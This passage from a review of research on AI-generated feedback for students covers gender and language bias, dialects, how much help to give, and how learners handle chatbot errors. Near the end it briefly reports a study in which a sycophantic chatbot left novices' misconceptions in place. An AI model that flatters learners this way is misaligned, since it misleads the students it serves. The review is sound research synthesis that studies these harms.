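*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) examined gender more closely, using 600 student essays and six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, the researchers swapped gendered words in the essays, so that "he" became "she" and "cowboys" became "cowgirls", or the reverse. In the other, they left the essays unchanged and described the author as John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school.

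Software converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers measured the difference between two pieces by the angle θ between their lists:

distance = 1 − cos θ

Two lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0. The researchers shuffled the group labels 5,000 times to estimate how much distance would arise by chance. They also requested feedback a second time on 300 unchanged essays and found hardly any difference beyond chance.

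Changing male words to female ones in essays shifted the feedback of all six models, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.29. The opposite swap had no clear effect. This difference is hard to interpret because the two swaps used different essays. The swapped words also mostly described people in the essays, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models treat female students.

The experiment with John and Emily is more relevant to that question. Three models gave both students much the same feedback. Feedback from the other three differed between the students, with effect sizes of 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B. Since the name, the pronouns and the type of school all changed together, any of them could have contributed to the differences.

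Du and colleagues also read samples, because a distance shows only that two comments differ, not whether either is worse. They found warmer, more personal language for female students but also more direct orders, while male students more often got suggestions that left the choice to them. The evidence for this difference in orders and suggestions is weak. On a measure of supportive phrasing, GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unstated. Tan and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with "consider" and "may" more common for female students and "try" more common for male ones. Both teams found a more emotional tone towards female students.

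*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) suggests that the prompt can matter far more than the student's gender. In the study, a model wrote essays about careers for men and women. With a neutral prompt, the gap in how independent and active the language made them seem was 0.019, small enough to be chance, but a deliberately biased prompt raised it to 0.343. A teacher's or developer's careless instruction could affect feedback in the same way, though the study did not look at comments on student work.

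### When a difference is warranted

Tan and colleagues accept that giving every student identical comments is not a solution, because differentiated instruction requires teachers to treat students differently. They think adapting to students may be better than ignoring their differences, provided that developers state openly how a model should adapt.

Teachers can test whether feedback should differ for a student labelled as a second-language learner or as having a disability by ignoring the label and considering only the student's current work, earlier work and requests. If these give a good reason for the difference, it is warranted. If only the label supports it, the feedback may differ in how it is delivered, such as in its language, length or format, but not in which parts of the work it should mark as right, wrong or worth improving.

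Suppose a student labelled as an English learner writes, "Service take too much time. My sister quit basketball because of it." The argument rests on one example, and "take" should be "takes". The feedback should focus on the need for more evidence, as a teacher's would if the student didn't have the label. It can use short sentences, include a translation and briefly mention "takes", but it shouldn't explain verb endings and ignore the argument. If the same verb error occurred ten times, a longer explanation would also be warranted, as it would for any student, whatever their first language.

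The same distinction applies to a student with a learning disability. Writing the comment in short sentences may help the student read it, but telling the student to write shorter sentences, as GPT-4o did in one of Tan and colleagues' examples, changes the goal of the essay. That advice is justified only if the student's own sentences are hard to follow.

The label "English learner" gives a model some information, since English learners may well make more verb errors on average, but it matters less as the model sees more of a student's work. In a hypothetical class, 60% of English learners and 20% of other students have trouble with verb endings. Those who have trouble get half of the endings wrong, and the rest get 5% wrong. If a student then writes ten verbs correctly, the probability of trouble falls to about 0.2% for an English learner and 0.04% for another student, so the label hardly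 matters after one paragraph. It would matter more if the model had only one line of work, but then asking a follow-up question is better than making an assumption.

Deleting all labels would not be enough, since names can have some effect and models may infer a student's background from the writing. It would also remove information about what the student needs to read the comment. A safer prompt describes the need instead of the group, for example "use short sentences and add a Spanish translation" instead of "the student is Hispanic". A school can check its prompt by requesting several comments on the same essay with and without the student information, then listing the problems mentioned in each set, which should be much the same.

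### Other languages

Translating a comment helps only if the model works well in the other language. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in English and six other languages. The models had to pick a student's misconception and the right feedback, each from four options, and tutor a weaker model playing a student with a wrong answer. The tutoring score rewards getting the student to the answer without giving it away. The table shows results for GPT-4o, the best model overall, with instructions in English.

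| Language | Misconception identified | Right feedback chosen | Tutoring score | Answer given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 53% | 95% | 3% |
| Arabic | 96% | 50% | 91% | 6% |
| Ukrainian | 96% | 50% | 91% | 4% |
| Hindi | 95% | 49% | 91% | 9% |
| Farsi | 95% | 50% | 86% | 7% |
| Telugu | 95% | 45% | 50% | 41% |
| Czech | 97% | 50% | 44% | 33% |

GPT-4o could choose a misconception from a list almost equally well in every language, but it was a much worse tutor in Telugu and Czech, where it often gave the answer away. A school that tested only its ability to identify misconceptions would miss this. The researchers noticed that the Czech conversations kept switching between formal and informal language. Part of the tutoring gap may come from the simulated student, which also had to understand the language, and machine translation may have made the other tasks harder. On those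 tasks, instructions in English usually worked better than translated ones, so a developer can write the instructions in English and ask for feedback in the student's language.

Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, found that English hints usually helped more than hints in the language of the problem, across 11 languages. But the "students" were small language models, which may understand English better than Telugu or Swahili, so the result doesn't show that human students should get hints in English. A child who has just moved to an English-speaking country may understand their home language better. No trial seems to have randomly assigned human students to get model feedback in either their home language or the language of the school.

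Extra training can help a model work in a language that was scarce in its original training data. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), training on tutoring dialogues substantially improved models in all ten African languages tested. The amount of suitable data also matters for marking. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained software to score middle-school students' science answers. When the training data included about 1,000 or more English learners, they found no bias against this group, but with only about 200 they found possible bias.

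### Dialects and disabilities

A student who writes "it don't dissolve" in a science answer may have the science right. A teacher may reasonably ask for standard English in a formal essay, but the comment should treat the wording as a matter of style for that task, not as evidence of poor understanding.

Models may not distinguish dialect from error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models tested favoured Standard American English when continuing a text, even when the user had written in African American English, and that grammar triggered this preference most strongly. Dialect can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), converting questions into African American English lowered accuracy by an average of 15.5% in the social sciences and 18.2% in the humanities. *Analyzing Dialectical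 Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar problem and traced part of it to particular grammatical rules.

These experiments tested how models answer questions or continue text. No study seems to have tested whether models' feedback contains more false alarms when students write in a dialect.

There is even less evidence on students with disabilities. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of the label "learning disability" but did not test writing by students who have one. Hardy points out that a teacher can often decipher a young child's phonetic spelling when a model cannot, and the same might be true of a dyslexic student's essay. A dictated answer could contain speech-recognition errors that a model marks as the student's own. Until someone measures how often this happens, schools should check the feedback on these students' work before offering it to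 them.

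## Deciding how much help to give, and when

A comment can be correct, easy to read and based on the student's own work, and still do too much of that work. Suppose a student rewrites 3(x + 2) = 18 as 3x + 2 = 18. If the model responds with a complete solution, the student can copy x = 4 without expanding the bracket. If it responds with "check line 1", a student who believes that the 3 multiplies only the x will see no mistake and stay stuck. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) attributes the idea to Koedinger and Aleven (2007), who described a trade-off between leaving students stuck and replacing the thinking they need to do in order to learn.

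### Answers, hints, questions and prompts to reflect

A model can help with the bracket error in at least four ways, which leave different amounts of work to the student.

| Form of help | Comment on 3x + 2 = 18 | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer with explanation | The 3 multiplies both terms, so line 1 should be 3x + 6 = 18. Then 3x = 12 and x = 4. | Read it and understand it |
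| Hint | Look at line 1. The number outside multiplies every term inside. | Apply the rule and solve the equation |
| Question | Which terms did you multiply by 3, and why? | Explain the step, notice the gap and solve the equation |
| Prompt to reflect | How could you test your answer before handing it in? | Choose a check, find the error and correct it |

Hints can also become stronger step by step. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence in intelligent tutoring systems: the first hint points to the error, the next states the rule and the last gives the answer. Some students click straight through to the last hint, so in effect they get the full answer at once.

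Help with the current exercise can reduce learning because the next one requires the student to remember the rule, see that it applies and carry it out, not just recognise a correct line. Reading a solution gives little practice in these skills, and it can hide the fact that the student couldn't have written it. But a beginner who has never understood the rule has nothing to remember, and a clear explanation may help that student more than another failed attempt.

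### Better practice and worse exams

The best-known evidence that help can backfire comes from a high school in Türkiye. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two mathematics tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 there in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice ones.

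The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had an open version of GPT-4, which worked much like ChatGPT. Others had a guarded version, whose prompt contained the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected students to make and an instruction to give hints but not the answer. The remaining classes had only their books and notes. The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

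| Condition | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded GPT-4 | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with open GPT-4 and 127% higher with the guarded version. On the exam, students who had used open GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, a loss of 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD. The guarded version avoided most of this loss but produced no gain, even though students who used it thought they had done better.

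GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The open version could therefore have harmed students by misleading them or by doing their work. The researchers favour the second explanation, because exam losses were not clearly larger on problems where GPT-4 made more logical errors. But their analysis doesn't settle the matter, because the estimated loss on problems where GPT-4 made no errors, 3.5 points, is too imprecise to rule out no loss at all. Results from the guarded version don't show which explanation is right either, because it had the correct solutions and also withheld them from students.

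Models of late 2026 rarely get high-school exercises wrong, but later evidence suggests that accuracy doesn't remove the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, some of them with an assistant that already had every solution and would give it if they typed "answer?". When the researchers took the assistant away without warning, those who had used it did worse than the comparison group on three further problems and were less persistent.

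Other trials have found no gain rather than a loss. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* describes a randomised programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which both groups with AI got higher exercise scores but showed no significant advantage in knowledge. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports that access to an AI tutor in a university proof course raised homework scores by 0.23 SD without improving exam results. The Turkish result therefore shows what can happen with open access, not what to expect from every chatbot. It also shows why practice scores can't replace an unaided test.

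### When the full answer does better

Cao and colleagues tested whether a model should always withhold the answer. They recruited 199 American college students online, with an average age of about 32. The lesson covered when pictures help people understand a text, and students practised on eight multiple-choice and five open-ended questions. GPT-5 used slides from the course to comment on each answer, and students could revise and resubmit.

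One group received the correct answer, an explanation and some suggestions straight away. The other group received layered feedback, which meant encouragement and hints after a first wrong answer, and the correct answer and explanation only if they failed again.

After adjustment for earlier scores, students who got the answer straight away averaged 11.24 out of 20 on the final test, compared with 10.40 for the layered group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 points, so the advantage could be trivial or fairly substantial. The layered group spent about the same time practising but reported more mental effort. They also found the feedback more encouraging and felt more independent, so a survey alone would have favoured the layered design even though its students scored lower on the test.

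Cao and colleagues suspect that some students in the layered group guessed quickly instead of thinking about the hints. Students in this group made three or more submissions on an average of 2.1 of the 13 tasks, compared with 1.5 in the other group, and students who did this on more tasks tended to score lower on the test. But students who understand less also need more attempts, so the repeated submissions may not have caused the lower scores.

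A difference in the feedback offers a simpler explanation. Students who got immediate answers read an explanation after every response, including correct ones. When students in the layered group answered correctly, the feedback described their strengths and gave advice for further learning but did not explain the answer. A student in that group who guessed correctly on a multiple-choice question would get praise without being told why the answer was right. The layered group probably saw far fewer explanations, so the experiment did not test only the order in which help arrived.

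The test also came immediately after practice and repeated the pre-test questions, so it did not measure whether either group remembered the material a week later. Still, explanations from a model can teach something. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study with 274 participants, people who received ChatGPT's help with mathematics had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help.

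### Telling students what to change or asking them to think

Questions and reflective prompts leave students to decide what to do, and they may do nothing. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) studied this for a semester in a design and programming course at the University of Queensland. The 329 students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and received a model's comments on their work before submitting it.

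The researchers randomly assigned each student to one type of comment. Directive comments told the student what to change, metacognitive comments prompted the student to think about the work, and hybrid comments did both. For a question about how web pages adapt to different screens, the directive comment gave a clearer wording, while the metacognitive comment asked whether the question made sense without the answer options. All three types also summarised the work and named its strengths.

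| Type of comment | Average length of suggestions | Students' work revised | Average quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 83 words | 21.1% | 3.62 |
| Metacognitive | 97 words | 12.1% | 3.72 |
| Hybrid | 134 words | 27.5% | 3.75 |

Students revised significantly less often after metacognitive comments than after directive or hybrid ones. The difference in how often they revised after directive and hybrid comments could be due to chance, and the differences in quality were not significant.

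Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students considered the reflective questions carefully and decided to keep their work as it was. It's also possible that students found a question easier to ignore than an instruction. Neither the time students took nor the final quality of their work shows which explanation is right. The groups took similar amounts of time between receiving the comment and submitting. In every group, at least 70% of the submissions were not revised, and many were already good.

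The trial did not test students without help, so it shows which comments prompted a revision but not which ones taught students to write better questions. For the bracket error, a safer comment would combine a reflective prompt with a specific action, such as substituting 16/3 into the original equation.

### Guiding students through a mistake

A much larger trial compared a guarded tutor with ordinary practice software. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a mathematics platform called NUMI in Hamilton County Schools, Tennessee. In March 2026, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 used NUMI for one lesson of about 50 minutes. About a week later, 6,327 of them took a short test without it.

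Each student watched a video and then worked through two exercises. The topic, access to the AI tutor and the rule for moving on were assigned at random. The mastery rule required three correct answers in a row before a student could move on, while free progression let students move on sooner.

Without AI, students saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. With AI, the first mistake started a guided walk-through, in which the tutor named a likely misconception and took the student through the solution in steps, checking understanding with short questions. After later mistakes, the software alternated between these walk-throughs and the worked solution. The trial therefore compares guided conversation with a written solution, which is a harder test for AI than a comparison with no help.

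Students with AI could also press a button for help before they answered. It offered two possible first steps, one correct and the other based on a common misconception. For the bracket equation, the choice would be between 3x + 6 = 18 and 3x + 2 = 18. After using the button, students had to attempt two more questions before they could use it again. The system also made further requests to a model to check each draft reply for correctness and rewrite weak ones, which the open tutor in Türkiye did not do.

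Practice with AI was slower but more accurate. When students could move on freely, AI reduced the number of questions they completed in the first exercise by about one and added 1.6 minutes. Under the mastery rule, students with AI completed about 7 questions, compared with 10 for students without it, but roughly the same share of each group reached three correct answers in a row.

The change was clearest after mistakes. Under the mastery rule, students without AI got the next question right 31.7% of the time, and AI raised this by 8.5 percentage points. It also cut the number of attempts before the next correct answer from 3.2 to 2.2, although reaching that answer took 2.9 minutes longer. These figures are less reliable than the test results because AI also reduced the number of mistakes, so the two groups' mistakes may differ in which kinds of students made them and how hard the questions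 were.

**The later gain was small.** Among students under the mastery rule, those with AI answered 40.2% of the test questions on the first practised exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% for those without AI. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). The two groups scored almost the same on the matching question from a topic they had not practised (34.1% and 33.9%), so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the gain.

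Three points is a small gain, but the lesson was short, and students under the mastery rule without AI scored only about three points higher on the practised question than on the unpractised one. If the estimate is right, AI roughly doubled the benefit of one lesson of practice on that exercise.

The comparison looks less favourable across both exercises and all four groups. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimated the effects with the model

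score = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × mastery + b₃ × AI × mastery

Here AI and mastery are each 1 if a student had them and 0 if not, and b₃ measures how much the effect of AI changes under the mastery rule. For the two practised questions on the test, the estimates were a = 0.780, b₁ = −0.041, b₂ = −0.040 and b₃ = 0.085. Putting in the four combinations of AI and mastery and dividing by two gives the scores in the table. The last column comes from the same calculation for practised minus unpractised questions.

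| Group | Practised questions correct | Advantage over unpractised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Free progression, no AI | 39.0% | 5.4 points |
| Free progression, AI | 37.0% | 4.7 points |
| Mastery, no AI | 37.0% | 4.9 points |
| Mastery, AI | 39.2% | 6.2 points |

Students with both AI and the mastery rule did no better on the practised questions than students with neither. The estimate for b₃ is statistically significant, but about half of it comes from the slightly lower score of students who had AI with free progression. The estimate is not significant when the outcome is the advantage of practised over unpractised questions. The trial gives some support to the idea that AI works better when students have to keep going after a mistake, but it offers little evidence to a school choosing between AI with the mastery rule and plain practice software.

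The mastery rule on its own raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise from about 30% to 58%, but it didn't improve scores on the later test. Students might have guessed the three answers correctly or forgotten the method within a week. A teacher who sees "mastered" on a dashboard should probably wait for the student's results on a later exercise before believing it.

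The results give little evidence about which students need this kind of help. The estimated gain on the first practised exercise was 3.0 points for students with above-median mathematics scores and 0.5 for the rest, 6.3 points for English learners and 0.4 for students with disabilities. All of these estimates are imprecise, and none of the differences between groups was significant. Oreopoulos and colleagues also report a gain of 5.9 points on harder topics and none on easier ones. However, students without AI got 44% of the test questions right on the "harder" topics and only 30% on the "easier" ones, so difficulty may not explain the difference in gains.

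### When the help should arrive

Software can control when students get help by delaying comments on submitted work or by requiring students to attempt the task before they can use AI.

*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) tested a short wait with 148 adults who were learning to make graphics with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback. One group received it after 5 seconds and another after 60, in both cases labelled as coming from AI. The group that waited longer wrote more complex programs, with an effect size of 0.55, but didn't spend significantly more time on the task. The pause may have given people a chance to think about their work, although two of them thought the software had a fault.

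Complexity here meant features such as more kinds of shapes, more colours and the use of loops. Having many of these features in a program doesn't show that the student learned more, and the study had no later test. The study justifies trying a brief pause, particularly where students tend to resubmit without reading, but not slowing down feedback everywhere.

A third group in the same experiment also waited 60 seconds, but their feedback was labelled as coming from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed the label spent about 28% more time on the task than those who had waited for feedback labelled as AI, but this difference was not significant after the planned correction for testing several outcomes. The 46% who did not believe the label wrote simpler code than people who knew their feedback came from AI. Belief was not randomly assigned, so the sceptics may have differed in other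 ways. But on this evidence a school has little to gain from presenting a model's comments as a teacher's, which would also be dishonest.

The case for requiring an attempt before help is stronger, because an attempt makes the student recall the rule and shows the model what the student can do. Students have to make an attempt before they can get written feedback on submitted work, but they can ask a chatbot beside the exercise for help before trying. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) tested an algorithm that decided when students could use AI. Those students learned more than students with unrestricted access, but it was less certain that they learned more than students without AI.

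Researchers have tried simpler rules too. In a Berlin trial described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some students could use a tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes. Reading isn't the same as attempting a problem, however, and a rule that requires an attempt can't guarantee a serious one. A student could type "7" to unlock the explanation without practising anything. Asking for a line of working or a one-sentence reason would make this harder.

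### Why the experiments disagree

Prior knowledge probably explains some of the conflict. Because of the expertise reversal effect, full explanations should suit beginners best. The participants in Cao and colleagues' experiment were probably beginners, since they averaged only a little over half marks even after practice. Beginners may also struggle to direct an open chatbot. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), people with very low prior knowledge gained no obvious advantage from ordinary access to a language model. But prior knowledge can't explain all of the conflict. Many students in Tennessee were also weak (64% of those under the mastery rule without AI got their first question wrong), yet guided steps worked at least as well for them as an immediate solution.

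Hint quality also matters, because a vague or mistaken hint wastes a student's attempt. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports that in one study only 75% of a model's hints for logic proofs were accurate, and that in another, programming hints were sometimes misleading or lacked detail near the end of the task. Giving the model failing test cases and a corrected program improved its hints. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), hints helped on average, but some students improved little or not at all.

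Although they look different, the results from Cao and colleagues and from NUMI both fit the idea that a student who has just made a real attempt and failed should get a complete explanation soon, preferably one that requires some thinking. The layered comments in Cao and colleagues' study delayed the explanation until a second failure. NUMI's tutor began explaining immediately after the first failure, but made the student answer questions along the way.

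What students have to do after getting help may matter just as much. In Türkiye, practice scores counted towards final grades, so asking GPT-4 for the answer brought an immediate reward, and the disadvantage appeared only in the exam. Under NUMI's mastery rule, copying the answer to one question did not give students the next two correct answers they needed, so they had less to gain from copying and more from understanding the explanation. This account fits the pattern in both trials, but the main evidence that the rule made AI more useful is one interaction effect that is statistically significant for one outcome and not for another.

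For the bracket error, a developer could combine these findings by having the model ask for an attempt first, then suggest that the student put 16/3 back into the equation. If the student still can't find the mistake, the model should explain why both terms need multiplying and have the student complete the corrected line. The student should then solve an equation such as 5(x + 1) = 20 with the chat closed, and another a week later. A complete beginner could start with the worked solution instead, but would still need to solve the later equations alone.

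## How students use the feedback, and whether they notice its errors

Whether a good comment on the line 3x + 2 = 18 helps depends on what the student does with it. The student may never open it, or may read that the 3 multiplies both terms and leave the line unchanged. A student can also believe a wrong comment, which is worse than ignoring it.

### Whether students use it at all

Many students never use the AI help available to them. In the large Turkish trial of personal messages, most of the active students in the message group never viewed one. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Some pupils worked on it alone, and others had an adult with them who encouraged them to use it but did not teach. The schools expected the roughly 350 pupils to complete at least two 30-minute sessions a week,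 according to *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them*. Although the schools had set time aside, nearly half of the pupils working alone never used the platform, and the rest averaged only a few minutes. Pupils with an adult beside them used it more.

A teacher who relies on such software for some pupils therefore has to arrange for an adult to keep them working. That takes some of the time the software was supposed to save, although the adult doesn't have to be able to teach reading.

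### Better comments, similar revisions

Students who do read a comment may not do much with it. Researchers at the University of Twente tested this in *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026). Seventy graduate students wrote an argumentative essay, received feedback and revised the essay. The researchers randomly assigned them to feedback from a teacher, a model with a plain prompt, or a model prompted to reason step by step. They judged the feedback and the essays with a rubric based on Toulmin's model of argument, which divides an argument into parts such as the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

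Feedback from the step-by-step prompt was rated higher than feedback from the plain prompt or the teacher, but the students who received it did not improve their essays significantly more than the others. The paper's title is slightly misleading, since essays in the AI groups did not improve clearly less than those in the teacher group.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With about 23 students in each group, a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD or more, which is larger than most effects of feedback. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) describes a larger trial in an economics course with 354 students. Teaching assistants edited suggestions from a model, and their students revised better than those who received feedback written without AI. The two results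 don't conflict, because a person edited the Michigan comments.

A better comment might not lead to a better essay, for several plausible reasons. A comment that covers every part of an argument may list more problems than a student has time to fix. Some problems, such as a missing counterargument, also require new thinking and take longer to fix than a misplaced comma. And students may decide that the essay is good enough, as many seem to have done with their work in the Queensland trial.

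Comments on a student's own answer seem to hold attention. Chen and colleagues describe a trial by Kinder and colleagues in which 269 trainee teachers in Germany judged a fictitious colleague's diagnosis of a pupil. Some trainees received comments that GPT-4 wrote on their own answers, and the others all received the same expert-written explanation. Trainees with the individual comments spent more time on each word of feedback and wrote longer answers about the next case. They also justified their decisions slightly better, but did not make more accurate ones.

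Whether the student manages to correct the mistake probably matters more. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) studied 99 people who practised with a Socratic tutor, which guides the learner with questions. Learners who resolved more of their errors did better on later questions that resembled the practice. This association was weaker than the one for getting the answer right at the first attempt (0.41 compared with 0.70), which is unsurprising because people who are right at once often knew the material already. The researchers held first-attempt successes constant, but they did not assign anybody to resolve more errors, so abler or more persistent learners may simply have resolved more errors and also done better afterwards.

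### Who students think wrote it

The little evidence there is suggests that students can't reliably tell a model's comments from a teacher's, which makes it harder for them to treat the model's comments with suitable caution. Chen and colleagues summarise an experiment by Rüdian and colleagues in which 32 students in a German seminar for future primary-school teachers received comments on an essay from either their teacher or Llama 3.0 70B. The model had ten earlier essays and the teacher's comments on them as examples. Of the 22 students who guessed the source, 13 (59%) were right. Random guessing would give 11 on average, and with so few students the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. When students did not know the source, they found the two kinds of comment about equally helpful and motivating.

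Walker and colleagues report that, in other studies, high school and college students rated AI feedback as more useful, motivating and clear than educators' feedback, even where the two led to similar learning. These ratings could reflect longer or friendlier comments as much as students' opinions of AI. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers need to give students feedback from the same model under different labels. Morris and Maes did this and found no clear effect.

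Students may forgive a machine more readily, or at least expect less of it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students explained pieces of code to tutors they perceived as human or AI. They reported five instances of tutor mistakes in each condition, and some complained that tutors of both kinds were "nitpicky" about wording. One participant wrote that some code copied a list without its non-string items, when it actually removed the strings. The AI tutor accepted the answer. The participant called the mistake "expected", but had noticed it only when the tutor showed model answers afterwards.

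### An experiment with planted errors

The most direct evidence on misleading AI help comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a chatbot into an online introductory statistics lesson with practice problems, and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic the learner was studying.

The 177 participants were college students and other adult learners. They could use the chatbot as they liked while they practised, and they could check its replies against an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. These conditions favoured noticing errors more than ordinary homework does, because a pupil at home is not paid to report mistakes and has seldom heard that the software might be wrong.

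According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the American institute where Li works, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who encountered none. Undetected errors also reduced learners' belief in their own ability, so some may have blamed themselves for the confusion.

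The reporting rate may understate how often learners had doubts, since they could suspect a reply without pressing the button. But it is unlikely that scores would have fallen by more than half if most learners had privately rejected the false information. Li and colleagues call the design quasi-experimental, meaning that who encountered errors was not decided purely at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A modest difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

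It is less clear how long the damage lasts. Learners solved the practice problems during the same session, with the chatbot still available, and on the topics it had got wrong. The gap therefore shows how strongly a false reply affects the next few answers, but not what learners would have believed a week later, after a lesson or a corrected exercise. The chatbot also made mistakes far more systematically than a good model does, so a school shouldn't expect average scores to halve. The worrying figure for everyday use is the 15%, because it suggests that learners will miss most errors even if there are few.

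Scores fell further among people with less prior knowledge and among women. Non-native speakers of English and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. These differences came from one sample of adults in one subject, and nothing in the results explains why women's scores fell further than men's.

There is little other research, and no experiment seems to have planted errors in comments on school pupils' own work and then tested those pupils without help some weeks later. Ethics committees might reasonably object to teaching children something false. However, researchers could plant errors briefly in material outside the curriculum, correct them at the end and test whether the correction worked.

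### Why the student who most needs feedback is least able to check it

Many learners in the statistics experiment checked a reply only if it clashed with what they already thought. This habit is sensible for somebody who knows the subject, but it doesn't help beginners catch errors that match their own misconceptions. For example, a student who believes that the 3 in 3(x + 2) multiplies only the x sees nothing suspicious in a comment that approves 3x + 2. If a comment wrongly rejects 3x + 6, a student who knows the rule well has a reason to look again, but one who has just learned it may abandon the rule.

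Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who used a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, and people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. Neither result proves that lowering trust would improve accuracy, because people who trust a chatbot less may also know more.

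A beginner also has reason to trust a fairly good model. The invented checker catches 90% of wrong steps and accepts 95% of right ones. Suppose both students now re-examine every criticism and reject the ones they think are mistaken. The stronger student's judgement is right 95% of the time and the weaker student's 70%.

| Per 1,000 steps | Student with 10% wrong | Student with 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
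| Correct criticisms received | 90 | 450 |
| False criticisms received | 45 | 25 |
| False criticisms the student rejects | 43 | 18 |
| Correct criticisms the student rejects | 5 | 135 |

Checking the feedback works very well for the stronger student, who rejects nearly all the false criticism and loses five useful corrections. The weaker student rejects 18 false criticisms but also 135 useful corrections, and would do better to believe everything, even though that means accepting all 25 false criticisms and the checker's approval of 50 wrong steps. General advice to be critical of AI doesn't help the weaker student, who lacks the knowledge needed to judge the feedback.

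A check that does not rely on the student's understanding can help. Substituting 16/3 into the original equation shows that something is wrong, regardless of the comment. But a student who ignores brackets would work out 3 × 16/3 + 2, get 18 and feel sure that the wrong answer was right. Many subjects also have no such test. Herklotz and colleagues, who audited comments on a statistics exam, say that errors students can easily recognise mostly waste time and cause frustration. They expect more lasting harm from convincing explanations that "silently" introduce a wrong concept. A student who spots an obvious error might even learn from working out why it is wrong.

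The style of a reply doesn't show whether it is correct, either. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated 150 algebra tutoring dialogues with models from 2024 and earlier. They judged 90% of the dialogues to be of high quality but only 56.6% entirely correct. A chatbot that never contradicts a beginner can also leave a misconception in place without stating anything false. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared novices who solved problems with a sycophantic chatbot and with a less sycophantic one. The novices rated statements about the topic as true or false before and after, and the less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

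Teachers can act on this when they decide who uses a chatbot and when. Li suggests that students use one only after they have learned the basics of a concept. That would reduce the harm from errors, but it would also withhold help from the students who struggle most, and beginners are often the ones who benefit from a full explanation. Showing a teacher-approved model answer after each exercise would have fewer drawbacks, and a model answer did expose the tutor's mistake about the list of strings.

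### Shorter replies and plainer corrections

Developers can also make errors easier to see. In a follow-up, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic, probably because there was less text around the flaw, but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

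The other version always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Because a constant warning appears on correct and incorrect replies alike, it can only make learners doubt everything a little more, and some may then stop using correct help. A warning would be more useful if it appeared mainly on replies that were likely to be wrong, for example where two checks of the student's work had disagreed.

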